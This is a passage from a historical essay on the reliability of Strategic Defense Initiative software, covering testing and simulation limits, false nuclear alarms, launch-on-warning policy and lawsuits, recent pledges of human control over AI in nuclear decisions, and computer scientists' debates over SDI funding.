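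It also assumes that testers draw their trials from the conditions of real use. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that this would require them to know what missiles and countermeasures to expect and to test in something close to a nuclear war. An enemy makes this much harder by choosing the conditions. Suppose the software can handle all but one of a thousand kinds of attack. A tester who picks kinds at random has about a 74 percent chance of running 299 trials without a failure. The tester would then conclude, correctly for attacks picked at random, that the software fails at most 1 percent of the time. But if Soviet engineers found the one attack that works, they would use it, and the shield would fail every time. That attack might also be one that no American had thought of, so it would not be on the tester's list and no number of trials would find it.

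When programmers correct a mistake, they produce a different program, and the old program's record no longer applies to it. A single correction after 299 successes puts the count back to zero, at least for anything the correction might affect. SDI's programmers could not stop making changes, because they would have to respond whenever the Soviet Union developed a new missile or decoy. The Soviet Union would therefore have some control over how often the Americans had to start testing again.

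### Simulated wars at the National Test Bed

SDIO planned to fill the gap with simulation. According to *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, SDIO began acquiring a National Test Bed in February 1986 to assess missile defences without building them. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the test bed as electronically linked facilities in different places that would run the proposed defences through "engagement" scenarios. SDIO expected to spend more than $900 million on it through 1993, but GAO found that the purchase was not going as planned.

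According to Adams, SDIO's testers would have to run the actual code rather than a rough imitation, and follow the whole chain of calculations from the first sighting of a missile to the prediction of its path. The Eastport panel recommended "in-line" testing, in which engineers replace simulated parts with real ones as they become available. A real tracking computer, for example, could receive signals from a simulated satellite and send orders to a simulated weapon.

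Such tests can find many serious faults. They could show that the computers fall behind in a heavy attack, or that two satellites count the same warhead twice. Engineers can repeat a simulated battle as often as they like and change one thing at a time, which they could never do with real missiles.

But a simulation has the same weakness that Smith found in proofs. It tests the program against a model of the world, and people who forgot the moon when they wrote the warning program would probably leave it out of the simulation too, so the program would pass. Smith made this objection in 1985, before SDIO started buying the test bed, and a CPSR study group published a critique of the test bed in 1988.

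The Office of Technology Assessment noted that engineers normally check a simulation by comparing its predictions with what happens. They can compare a flight simulator with an aircraft, and SDIO could compare parts of its simulation with real rocket launches. It could not do the same for the atmosphere during a nuclear war, or for Soviet tricks that nobody had seen. Repeated failures in simulated battles would show that the software was undependable. Repeated successes would give SDIO some reason for confidence but no way to measure how much, and the office remarked that nobody would license a pilot who had spent many hours in a simulator but had never flown.

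SDIO's spending shows how much it relied on this method. By June 1987 it had spent or committed about $276 million on battle-management research. By the office's count, about $78 million of this was for simulations and the technology to run them. Research on proving programs correct got $4.6 million, fault tolerance $3.1 million, and new methods of software engineering $2.5 million.

Two years after the study came out, GAO's *SDI Needs Stable Design and Adequate Testing* (1990) reported that there was still no way to demonstrate the shield's first phase outside a real missile attack, so much of the evidence for it would have to come from simulation. SDIO had also dramatically changed its 1988 design in January 1990. Any results that depended on the old design would have been of limited use for the new one.

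### A "significant probability" of catastrophic failure

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study whether SDI could meet its software requirements. The office's advisory panel included Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had argued against each other at MIT, and Gerold Yonas, SDI's former chief scientist. The office delivered a classified version in August 1987, then spent months negotiating with the Pentagon over what it could publish. The public version came out in May 1988 without the last three chapters, which covered ways to defeat or destroy the shield.

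The office concluded that there was a "significant probability" that the system would suffer a "catastrophic failure" the first time anyone used it in a real war. By "significant" it meant large enough to take seriously. It defined a catastrophic failure as performance at 10 percent or less of the expected level, a threshold it admitted was arbitrary. By that definition, a shield expected to stop 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000.

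The office gave no number for the probability and said there was no accepted way to calculate one. Its finding was a judgement based on how other large programs had behaved when they were new, and those had usually become dependable only after long use and many corrections. The office also thought the software might never pass a realistic peacetime test, because each repair could cause a new fault, and it did not expect software engineering to improve fast enough to change this.

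SDIO officials replied that the problems would be manageable and that they could test the system adequately. They pointed out that the armed forces had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis air-defence system without testing either completely.

Newspapers reported on the study in April, before its public version appeared. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, drawing on a report in the *Washington Post*, said that the shield "likely would" fail catastrophically. This went further than the study, since a risk can be large enough to take seriously and still be well below even odds. The Heritage Foundation likewise counted the study among those claiming that nobody could design a working battle-management system, and called that claim incorrect. The study was closer to Parnas's more careful argument that nobody would have good grounds for trusting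 the system.

The study also conceded a point that SDI's supporters could use. It accepted that a government might decide to trust software that had passed every test people could devise in peacetime, on the familiar argument that even an uncertain defense can deter an attack. If it did deter one, nobody would learn whether the defense would have worked.

Some software developers were undecided but thought the attempt worth making. They would build the system in stages, starting from the lessons of earlier missile defences, and test each stage realistically. They would also keep other options open, at some cost, so that the country could abandon the shield if nobody could show it was trustworthy.

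### Systems that people trust without a full trial

Programmers can sometimes trust a program the first time it matters, even without a full trial, if they have something else to rely on. NASA's programmers write software, typically 50,000 to 125,000 lines long, that works out which way a satellite is pointing. They have to finish it before the launch, and it has to work once the satellite is in space. They can be confident in it because they start from the program for an earlier satellite, keep much of it, and change the parts that deal with new sensors.

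The Office of Technology Assessment looked for such grounds by comparing SDI with Safeguard and the telephone network:

| Reason to trust the software | SDI | Safeguard | Telephone network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and hard use | No | No | Yes |
| Predictable surroundings | No | No | Yes |
| Failures cost little | No | No | Yes |
| Stable requirements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Well-understood predecessors | No | Yes | Yes |

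The telephone network, which Solomon Buchsbaum had offered the Senate as a comparison, showed that people could build and run a huge system of scattered computers, but not that such a system would work the first time. Engineers who designed and maintained Bell's switching systems wrote to Congress that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when first installed in the network, even after rigorous tests. They estimated that the software had about one error per thousand lines when it entered service. At that rate, a missile defense system with ten million lines of code would start with about 10,000 errors. Many would be harmless, but nobody would know which ones. When a new telephone switch fails, the company can reroute calls or put the old switch back, and most callers only have to dial again. Kuhn (1997), who studied failures in the American network, found that human intervention was one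 of the keys to its reliability, but SDI's operators would have had only minutes to intervene.

The space shuttle is a better comparison for software that must work on first use. NASA put two astronauts on its first flight into orbit, in 1981, trusting their lives to software that had never flown such a mission. Four computers ran identical programs and voted on the important calculations, while a fifth ran a different program as a backup. On an early launch attempt, a fault in this protective arrangement kept the backup from synchronising with the other four, and NASA had to postpone the flight 20 minutes before lift-off.

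The shuttle shows that simulation and careful engineering can justify trusting a complicated system before anyone has fully tried it. But NASA knew the planned route and could study the forces the shuttle would meet, none of which would change to defeat the software. NASA could also postpone the launch, as Parnas had said at MIT.

Aegis, one of SDIO's examples, is a closer comparison because its software has to deal with an enemy. In 1988 the office described it as perhaps the most advanced system the Pentagon had deployed, but noted that its success was "not yet fully determined". Aegis therefore showed that the armed forces were willing to deploy such software based on tests and simulations, but not that they were right to do so. If Aegis failed in its first battle, the Navy might lose a ship, but it could correct the program on its other ships before the next battle.

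## Whether a person would still decide

When nobody can be sure what a program will do, the usual precaution is to have a person approve its decisions. This had worked in missile warning since 1960. Computers raised false alarms, and people caught them before anyone fired. But those checks took several minutes, and weapons that hit missiles in the boost phase would have only a few minutes in total.

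### The April 1984 hearing

If a rocket's engines burn for 200 seconds, the defence has 200 seconds to notice it, decide that it is an attacking missile and destroy it. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) gives the timings of the existing American warning sensors. Infrared satellites could detect a burning engine within seconds, and the processed data were ready within minutes. The radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain picked up a missile only about halfway through its half-hour flight, long after its engines had stopped. So unless SDIO put a second kind of sensor into orbit, the boost-phase weapons would have to fire on the infrared data alone.

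Reaching the president, explaining the situation and waiting for an answer could easily use up the 200 seconds. DARPA had already accepted in its 1983 plan that missile defence would probably have to be almost entirely automatic.

In April 1984, officials including George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and Robert Cooper of DARPA also conceded to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the weapons might have to fire too soon after a launch for anyone in the White House to decide. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running the *Star Wars* robot R2-D2 for president, since he would at least always be on line. When Tsongas asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision, Keyworth said that he certainly had not told him.

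Senator Joseph Biden asked whether a mistake might provoke the Soviet Union into a real attack. When he asked the witnesses to suppose that the president himself made an error, Cooper interrupted to say that they might have the technology to make that impossible. Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

Cooper was answering a hostile question on the spot, so his remark is weak evidence of what DARPA meant to build. In its plan, DARPA expected machines to take over enough work that people could concentrate on setting objectives and making the most important judgements. But in the boost phase the most important judgement is whether to shoot, and people would have no time to make it.

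A president could get around this by authorising the weapons in advance, during a crisis, to fire at anything that looked like a mass launch. The Eastport panel's design, which kept the authority to fire at the top, would allow for that. Although a person would then have given permission to fire, the software would still determine whether there was an attack, and the warning computers had already got that wrong several times.

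### The moon, the tape and the chip

When the radar at Thule mistook the rising moon for missiles in 1960, the warning system reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, according to Borning. That figure could account only for possibilities the designers had thought of. If the missiles had been real, the officers would have had about 15 minutes before impact. They doubted the warning partly because Khrushchev was in New York, which the radar could not detect.

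The second case began with a human mistake. On 9 November 1979, a test tape of a simulated attack was running on a computer at NORAD, the command in Colorado that watches for attacks on North America, and somebody had connected that computer to the live warning system. The alert lasted six minutes, and ten fighters took off from bases in the northern United States and Canada. The duty officers held a Threat Assessment Conference, the second of three levels of formal alarm. The first is fairly routine. The third brings in the president, and nobody had called it by 1987.

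The third case is the best documented. At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the bomber and missile command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles coming from the Soviet Union, and a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles.

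Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The senior duty officers at the three command posts conferred and soon had good reasons to doubt the attack. NORAD, where the data came from, saw nothing. The numbers on the screens followed no logical pattern, and each command post's screens showed something different. The officers cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds.

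The cause was a single faulty chip in a computer that passed NORAD's results to the other command posts. To check that the lines worked, this computer constantly sent filler messages in the same form as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it put random digits in place of the zeros, so "000" might arrive as "002" and then as "200". Ordinary commercial systems add a check number to each message so that the receiver can reject a garbled one, but the designers had not used any such method here. NORAD left everything connected in the hope of seeing the fault again. It recurred three days later, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

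Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the 1980 alerts for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Borning relied mainly on their report, and a lawyer later quoted it at the hearing in the Ninth Circuit case *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985). Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine first-level conferences, or nearly seven a day. Each resulted from a real physical event that the sensors detected or from a change to the sensors themselves. So people were constantly sorting harmless events from possible attacks, even without faults like the chip's.

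Opponents of nuclear weapons disagreed about how close these errors had come to causing a war. In *‘Launch On Warning’*, an article for the activist group Science for the People, Schaefer wrote that several had come "dangerously close" to setting off a chain of events leading to war. Borning thought the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles. People had time to notice that a computer was malfunctioning, and NORAD's procedures required a second, independent kind of sensor to confirm an attack.

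I find no conflict between that reassuring verdict and the worry about SDI once the times are compared.

Borning's reassurance assumes that people have minutes to decide, which a boost-phase defence would not give them. The officers in June 1980 took 192 seconds to establish that nothing was happening. If they had been guarding against rockets that burn for 200 seconds, they would have had eight seconds left to shoot. At five missiles a second, the rate in the earlier example, the weapons could have dealt with 40 of the 1,000 missiles.

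### Two alert systems that watch each other

Borning was more worried about what the alert itself might cause. One chip had led about 100 bomber crews to start their engines and missile crews to go on higher readiness. Soviet observers could have seen some of this and raised their own readiness. American sensors might then have detected the Soviet preparations, and each country would have taken the other's precautions as evidence of an attack. Borning therefore treated the two countries' warning systems and weapons as a single system. The European armies had reacted to one another's mobilisations in much the same way in 1914.

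The Pentagon said it had seen no rise in Soviet readiness after the June alert. But Assistant Secretary of Defense Thomas Ross said "I'm going to duck that question" when a reporter asked him about the danger of escalating responses.

Separate harmless events can also look like parts of one plan. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets turned out to be swans. The fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. NATO's war plan at the time called for a single massive nuclear attack.

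A false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis because officers have more reason to believe it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sensors falsely report an attack on one day in 1,000 and never miss a real one. In a quiet year, the officers put the chance of an attack on any given day at one in a million, so an alarm is about 1,000 times more likely to be false than real. In a severe crisis, they might put the chance at one in 100, and the same alarm would be real about ten times out of eleven. The officers would be reasoning correctly both times, but in the crisis they might start a war over a false alarm caused by a faulty chip.

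As far as the public knew, nobody had ever tested the American and Soviet systems while both countries were on high alert. Borning also could not find out whether the Soviet system had produced false alarms. It had produced at least one, in September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported American missile launches and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. The public learned of this only after the Cold War.

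### The pressure to launch on warning

A country that launches on warning has to trust its sensors before any warhead has exploded. The National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) traces the policy to American war plans. Planners classed Soviet missile bases, air bases and command centres as "time urgent" targets and wanted to be able to hit them as soon as a warning came in.

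More accurate missiles added to the pressure. The old American Titan II typically landed within about 1,300 metres of its target, and the newer Minuteman III within about 280, close enough to threaten missiles in hardened silos. Soviet missiles had improved in the same way. A government that feared losing its silos could wait and rely on its submarines, or it could launch its missiles before the silos were hit. In May 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey told senators that the new MX missiles would be vulnerable in their silos "only if we ride out the attack", but they would not say whether the United States intended to do so.

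Officially, launch on warning was only an option. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command defended it, arguing that the Soviet Union could never be sure the Americans would not use it. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, testified that in practice the forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning" because commanders doubted that they could absorb an attack and still retaliate.

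Richard Garwin, the physicist who described at Stanford how SDI could be fooled, wanted a limited version of launch on warning in case American submarines ever became vulnerable. About 50 missiles would take off unarmed when redundant infrared satellites detected a massive attack, and a coded command would arm them in flight. He calculated that random signals were extremely unlikely to match the code, and that even with 1,000 stray signals a minute, the risk of accidental arming would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

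Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it missed most of what could go wrong. Garwin's plan gave up checking warnings with a second kind of sensor, so a false warning could lead officials to launch deliberately. Garwin wanted the missiles unarmed partly for that reason, but the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles approaching and could not know they were unarmed.

Borning expected any government that adopted launch on warning to activate it only during a crisis. But the country would then depend on its sensors just when its officers were most inclined to believe them. Better equipment could reduce the risk but not remove it. Carter (1985), writing in *Scientific American*, raised the possibility that some uncertainty about nuclear war would always remain, however good the equipment and well trained its users.

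### Clifford Johnson goes to court

Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, took up the issue after the United States deployed cruise missiles in his home town. With CPSR's advice and endorsement, he sued Weinberger on 29 February 1984, acting as his own lawyer. He asked a federal court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional in peacetime.

Neumann's digest reprinted Johnson's complaint. Johnson argued that launch on warning left too little time for the president or anyone else to exercise competent judgement, so the procedure was essentially autonomous and a computer error could start a war. He claimed that it surrendered Congress's constitutional power to declare war and the president's power as commander in chief, and that it violated the United Nations Charter, which requires countries to settle disputes peacefully.

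The district court dismissed the case on 18 July 1984 without deciding whether he was right. It treated launch on warning as a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress.

Three appeal judges heard arguments in San Francisco a year later. John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether launch on warning belonged in court, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He argued that presidents could commit forces without a declaration of war if the action was limited, and that a nuclear launch would at least be limited in time. A judge replied, "It would be very limited in time for everyone."

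The judges pressed Johnson's side too. One asked whether the capability existed or was only under development, and his lawyer, Claudia Brisson, gave an uncertain answer. Another thought that being able to respond at once would be a powerful deterrent. He also asked about a fleet of foreign bombers approaching Pearl Harbor, and Penrose agreed that the president could send up interceptors without convening Congress.

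Johnson sued again, and that case was under way when Borning's article appeared in February 1987. This time he alleged that Weinberger was already operating a launch-on-warning capability, which addressed the judge's question about whether it existed. He also changed his account of who would make the decision. Brisson had told the appeal judges that the president was handing his power to a computer, but Johnson now claimed that the president was handing it to subordinates.

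The lawsuits did not end the policy. In May 2000 George W. Bush, then running for president, was still criticising the capacity to launch within minutes of warning as an unnecessary relic, according to the National Security Archive (2001).

### The case for automatic defence

Brisson conceded that Star Wars was outside Johnson's claim. When a judge asked whether Johnson objected to missiles that only intercept other missiles, she said no. An interceptor fired by mistake would probably hit nothing or destroy a rocket, while a nuclear missile fired by mistake could destroy a city. It makes sense to let a machine fire when waiting is dangerous and a mistaken shot would do little harm, and a defensive weapon comes much closer to meeting those conditions than a nuclear missile does.

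Biden's question at the hearing shows the limit of this argument. If the defence mistook a Soviet space launch for an attack during a crisis, the Soviet Union would see American weapons destroy its rocket from orbit and might reasonably conclude that the war had started. The mistake would do little harm only if Soviet commanders stayed calm, and they would be under the same pressure as the Americans.

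People also make mistakes, and more time does not always prevent them. In 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner more than two hours after it had entered their airspace, just before it left. The 1979 alert began when a person made a wrong connection. When Neumann announced his digest, John McCarthy complained on a Stanford bulletin board that the announcement considered the risks of using computer systems but ignored the risks of not using them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that human control is safe, but Ornstein, Smith and Suchman, in their assessment of DARPA's plan, had doubted that either people or computers could decide reliably under such conditions.

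Martin Moore, who had written the software for destroying stray missiles, thought that somebody would eventually give a machine life-and-death authority over the whole planet, whether for missile defence or for launch on warning. He wanted the best programmers to work on making such a system reliable, because worse ones would build it if they refused. Borning saw the same dangers but thought it irresponsible to adopt weapons and policies that assumed the computers would not fail. He thought the pressure to launch on warning came from relying on missiles in fixed, vulnerable places. Removing those missiles would give people more time, which better software could not do.

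### Human control in late 2026

Some engineers still want to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* counts AI among the technologies whose safety nobody can assure, and recommends using as little software as possible where hardware is easier to check.

Governments have made a narrower promise, that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Biden, by then president, and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed on this in November 2024. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

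US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

The 2024 promise does not rule out launch on warning, because a president who approves a launch within a few minutes has still made the decision. It also does not cover interceptors. Bessent's version would cover them, but without a text it is unclear whether an officer who switches on an automatic defence the day before an attack counts as "involved".

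## Whether to object on technical or on political grounds

CPSR's members wanted to keep computers from starting a nuclear war, but they disagreed about how to make the case in public. Lucy Suchman often led discussions about whether to argue that the military work was wrong or that it would fail. By the summer of 1982, before the group incorporated, members were debating why the physicians' campaign had been so effective and whether "purely" technical expertise could serve political ends, according to Finn and DuPont.

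### What a computer scientist could claim to know

Brian Smith wanted CPSR to talk about the limits of computing because its members knew more about that than other people did. Many constituents could tell a senator that nuclear weapons were immoral, but few could explain why a program that had been proved correct might still mistake the moon for missiles. Technical arguments also let people with different politics work together, since someone who wanted a larger army could still agree that the software would fail. Finn and DuPont find that members rarely discussed party politics and that CPSR did not require them to share an ideology.

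The group kept part of the moral discussion to its own meetings. In its first newsletter, in 1983, Suchman and John Larson, co-directors of the Palo Alto chapter, described local meetings as a place to discuss "the underlying morality of technologies designed for global warfare". In public, members would comment specifically on the role of computers in nuclear weapons and strategy.

The public argument still contained a moral judgement. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Ornstein, Smith and Suchman argued that because AI systems were unreliable, nobody should use them for decisions that might have devastating consequences. An engineer might be able to estimate that a warning system will produce a serious false alarm once in twenty years, but she can't use engineering to decide whether that is too often. CPSR could make this judgement almost without argument because hardly anyone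 wanted an accidental nuclear war. The disagreement was about the facts, on which CPSR's members had some authority.

### Weizenbaum's objection, and the trouble with both kinds

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT professor who spoke beside Parnas in the 1985 debate, had made a moral objection years before. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not make computers do certain things, even if the computers can do them. One of his examples was research on speech recognition, which the Navy hoped would let it control ships by voice. Weizenbaum would not advise his students to work on it. He saw it as a step towards an automated battlefield, so he would have had more reason to object if it had succeeded.

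Critics who object only on technical grounds can lose their argument if the technology improves. If CPSR tells Congress that military software is unreliable, Congress may decide to pay for research on reliable software. Commander Offutt gave much the same answer when Parnas resigned.

The linguist Noam Chomsky warned about relying on technical criticism in 1969, during a dispute over an earlier missile defence. Science for the People, an activist magazine, quoted the warning in its January 1986 issue. Chomsky thought the defence might be more dangerous if it worked, because a government that no longer feared retaliation would have less reason to restrain itself. A critic who argues only that a missile defence will fail seems to accept that a working one would be acceptable.

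How soon a technical objection becomes outdated depends on its content. CPSR's speakers told audiences that the SDI software would be too large and complex to trust, a claim that better programming tools could weaken. Parnas's points about testing and specifications were much less vulnerable to such improvements, because no tool would let programmers rehearse the war or give them a reliable description of Soviet decoys.

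A computer scientist has no special authority to object on moral grounds. Weizenbaum understood computers better than most people, but this did not make him a better judge of nuclear deterrence than a priest or a general. The general might also have a moral argument, since he might believe that an automatic defence would save millions of lives. When CPSR put Weizenbaum on stage at MIT, the question was whether anyone could meet the computing requirements, and he argued about specifications.

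The profession was also reluctant to discuss the politics of its work. Since the Vietnam War, some computer scientists had wanted institutions such as the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, to speak out against military uses of computing. *The Boundaries of Responsibility* (Kennedy, 2025) reports that in 1984 computer scientists issued a public statement on reliability and professional responsibility that rejected those calls. CPSR could discuss the reliability of weapons with reluctant colleagues without first persuading them that professional bodies should take political positions.

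### How Parnas's position changed

Parnas introduced his 1985 essays by saying that his conclusions were "not based on political or policy judgments", and he contrasted himself with the many academic critics of SDI who had opposed earlier defence work.

This made him useful to politicians. In *SDI barrier cannot hold*, a column his staff sent to college newspapers, the Democratic congressman Mrazek (1985) stressed that Parnas had nothing against defence research. He also cited 47 physicists at the University of Illinois who had refused SDI grants. Their spokesman, Larry Smarr, said the shield "will not do what it was meant to do". Mrazek had political objections of his own, such as the danger of moving the arms race into space, but he relied on scientists who had rejected SDI for technical reasons.

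By January 1987 Parnas was talking freely about politics. In his *Peace Magazine* interview, he called nuclear weapons immoral because they inevitably hurt innocent people, and said he would not work on them for any country. He wanted no more contracts with the American military, which he no longer considered a force for security. But he was not a pacifist. He admired Switzerland, whose forces threatened only invaders, and thought more precise weapons might do good in the hands of an international police force. He said SDI's claims were so ridiculous that they had opened the eyes of "even the voluntarily blind like myself".

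Parnas's objections were probably not political from the start, since he had already worked for the Navy for fourteen years when he spoke out, and he expected to lose his contracts for it. In any case, his claims about specifications and testing are true or false regardless of his political views, including his views on Switzerland.

Parnas connected his technical and moral objections in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*, an essay about why he had resigned. He argued that professionals are responsible for their own actions and can't leave moral decisions to an employer. They have to ask whether their work benefits society, and whether it solves the real problem or only satisfies the person paying for it. In 1985 he had asked, without answering, whether it was honest to take SDI money while knowing that the shield was impossible, and in this essay he answered that it was not.

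Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge will collapse. She needs her training to know this, but she doesn't need special moral authority to see that she should not take a fee for designing it, or an opinion about whether the town should have a bridge. Parnas's argument similarly avoids much of the trouble with a purely moral objection, because it asks only for ordinary honesty once the technical question is settled. But it still depends on the answer to that question. Charles Seitz believed the software was feasible, so he was not being dishonest by staying on the panel.

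CPSR gave Parnas its Norbert Wiener Award in 1987, according to his curriculum vitae. Wiener, a mathematician and computing pioneer, said after the Second World War that he did not expect to publish any more work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

### What military money did to research

Terry Winograd was worried about how military funding affected universities, whether or not any of the weapons worked. He had belonged to an earlier activist group, Computer People for Peace. He wrote about military funding in CPSR's newsletter in 1984 and later wrote a Stanford report on Strategic Computing and the universities. By then the Pentagon was paying for most academic computer science. The National Science Foundation's share of the money for basic research in the field had fallen from 69 percent in 1976 to about 31 percent in 1985.

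Winograd thought that Pentagon money could influence research in subtle ways. Suppose a researcher who studies speech recognition can apply for a small grant to help deaf people or a large one to help fighter pilots. She takes the large one and works on short commands in noisy cockpits, and her students become experts in that. Ten years later some of them review other people's proposals and consider cockpit noise an obviously important problem. The Pentagon has then changed the direction of the field without giving any orders.

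The conditions attached to SDI money were easier to see. The MIT physicist Vera Kistiakowsky told Science for the People that the programme covered 17 narrow areas and that scientists whose work stopped fitting would lose their support. Sheldon Krimsky, who taught environmental policy at Tufts University, objected to the funding in an essay the magazine excerpted. He expected the Pentagon to restrict publication of the most useful results, and he complained that its staff, rather than independent scientists in the same field, would choose most of the projects. He also argued that a university that took the money would become "a financially interested party" in debates about nuclear weapons, when the public needed its independent advice.

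Many researchers thought that SDI would pay for good science even if it never produced a shield. This was reasonable, since military money had already paid for the ARPANET and much of artificial intelligence. SDIO also presented its university grants as general research without conditions. A researcher could take the money for work on lasers or parallel computers, publish the results, and let the military find out for itself that the shield was impossible. If she refused, SDIO might give the grant to somebody less able.

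Parnas recalled in the interview that scientists who knew Reagan's shield was not real often told him, "but it is good for my laboratory". Old friends wrote to him that any way of getting more money for their research was legitimate. In the resignation letter that Finn and DuPont quote, he wrote that some speakers at the panel's first meeting "could not hide their delight" at the unlimited technical challenges of an unattainable goal.

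Those who argued for taking the money were probably right that some of the research would have been valuable. But Congress was voting for a missile defence, and scientists' applications affected what it believed about the chances of getting one. The Pentagon repeatedly pointed out that SDIO had received 2,600 research proposals. A member of Congress could easily take that number as a sign that scientists had confidence in the shield, even if many of the applicants did not.

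*Computing, research, and war* grew out of a 1987 course on military computing at the University of California, Irvine. It argued that responsible computer scientists could accept military support, though some had good reasons to refuse it, but that they had to examine and debate it openly. This standard was less demanding than Parnas's, but researchers who worked on such questions still had trouble finding jobs and getting promoted.

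### The pledge to refuse SDI money

In the summer of 1985, university scientists began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. Physicists at Illinois and Cornell helped draft it. By early 1986 more than 2,400 professors and 1,700 graduate students had signed, according to an article by Seth Shulman in Science for the People. The pledge had spread to over 100 universities, and a majority of the faculty had signed it in 30 physics departments and 13 other science and engineering departments. At the 14 top-ranked physics departments, more than 56 percent of the faculty had signed by November 1985.

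The signers objected on both grounds, calling SDI "technically dubious and politically unwise". They argued that a defence reliable enough to protect the population was not feasible in the foreseeable future, and that a more limited one would encourage both countries to build more weapons. This answered Chomsky's worry fairly well, because the objections applied whether the shield failed or partly worked. The only case they did not cover was a perfect shield, which the signers did not expect.

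Technical objections seem to have drawn many of the signatures. David Wright, a physicist who helped to draft the pledge, doubted that it would have had such wide support without broad agreement among scientists that SDI made no technical sense. But signing also meant refusing SDI money. Probstein, an MIT mechanical engineer whom SDIO had offered money, did not think SDI made sense, but admitted that he "wasn't brave enough to turn the money down immediately". He worried about what he would do if his other funds ran out. His colleague Melcher, who was collecting signatures among MIT's electrical engineers, found that each one took at least an hour of discussion.

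Some people went further. The Tufts faculty called SDI research objectionable on "technical, political, and moral grounds" and voted to ask the university to block it on campus. The university's president opposed the move until the trustees could consider it. Some of the pledge's drafters had thought about a similar ban at Cornell but dropped the idea because it raised questions of academic freedom. Krimsky thought a university could refuse such research without violating academic freedom, but an individual pledge avoided the problem because it bound only its signers. At Berkeley, the physicist Charles Schwartz decided to stop teaching the regular courses that trained physicists and engineers because most of their jobs would be in weapons work.

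The boycott's direct effect on SDI was probably small. A Pentagon spokesman expected none, and James Ionson, who ran SDIO's programme for innovative science, reportedly joked that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. Shulman reported that universities were due to get only about 5 to 10 percent of the money. Most of the rest would go to industry and the national laboratories, where the organisers had made little progress. Even if the boycott had ruined half of the university research, far more than anyone claimed, SDI would have lost 2.5 to 5 percent of its work.

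Supporters of the boycott thought SDIO was more worried than it admitted. They pointed out that it had taken over some researchers' existing grants, in several cases without telling them. One such switch, at Boston College, became known only when the *Chronicle of Higher Education* published the full list of academic researchers receiving SDI money. An observer wondered why SDIO would do this if it had so many good proposals. The takeovers are weak evidence of worry, because SDIO had built most of its programme out of existing research from the start.

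The pledge was more effective as publicity. Mike Weissman, one of the Illinois physicists who drafted it, suspected that SDIO had wanted university scientists mainly as "advertising for the program". He thought the boycott had the opposite effect, since Congress was now hearing about thousands of scientists who would not take SDIO's money. Weizenbaum told the magazine that he had never seen anything like it and was encouraged that his colleagues were thinking so responsibly about military funding.

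### McCarthy's idea of social responsibility

John McCarthy, who defended the SDI software, also had a different idea of what social responsibility meant. His files contain a short draft for an organisation that "we might call" Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. The earlier of its two versions dates from 29 August 1984, two years after the real CPSR chose its name. CPSR had many members from Stanford, where McCarthy taught, so he was probably making a point about the existing group. Nothing in the file shows that he circulated the draft or tried to start the organisation.

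In *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984), McCarthy argued that computers could improve society in many ways and that professionals had a responsibility to find them. He complained that organisations mostly used computers to do their old work more cheaply and rarely thought about how customers, employees or students might benefit. His first proposal was to stop people from practising with bogus medical and legal degrees. Databases would hold enough personal details, perhaps including fingerprints, that an impostor could not match them. He also listed Dialnet, a project for connecting computers over ordinary telephone lines.

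McCarthy had a fair point that a profession can do harm by failing to build useful things. His example of a national fingerprint database also shows why others wanted a group that looked for dangers, because the database could be used to watch people as well as to catch fake doctors. By the end of the decade, CPSR was opposing parts of a national police database.

In his dispute with the SDI critics the following summer, McCarthy wrote in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that "there is no law of computer science" against verifying even the most complex programs. This made the task harder for computer scientists who criticised SDI, because they had nothing comparable to the laws of nature that physicists could appeal to.

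### Why the public argument was about reliability

According to the historian Rebecca Slayton, physicists treated missile defence as a set of simple systems subject to physical laws, while computer professionals treated it as a complex system that people would have to build. In *Speaking as scientists*, she finds that physicists eventually reached some consensus, but computer professionals remained divided between theory and practice. The exchange between McCarthy and Parnas fits this division well, since McCarthy argued from theory and Parnas from practice.

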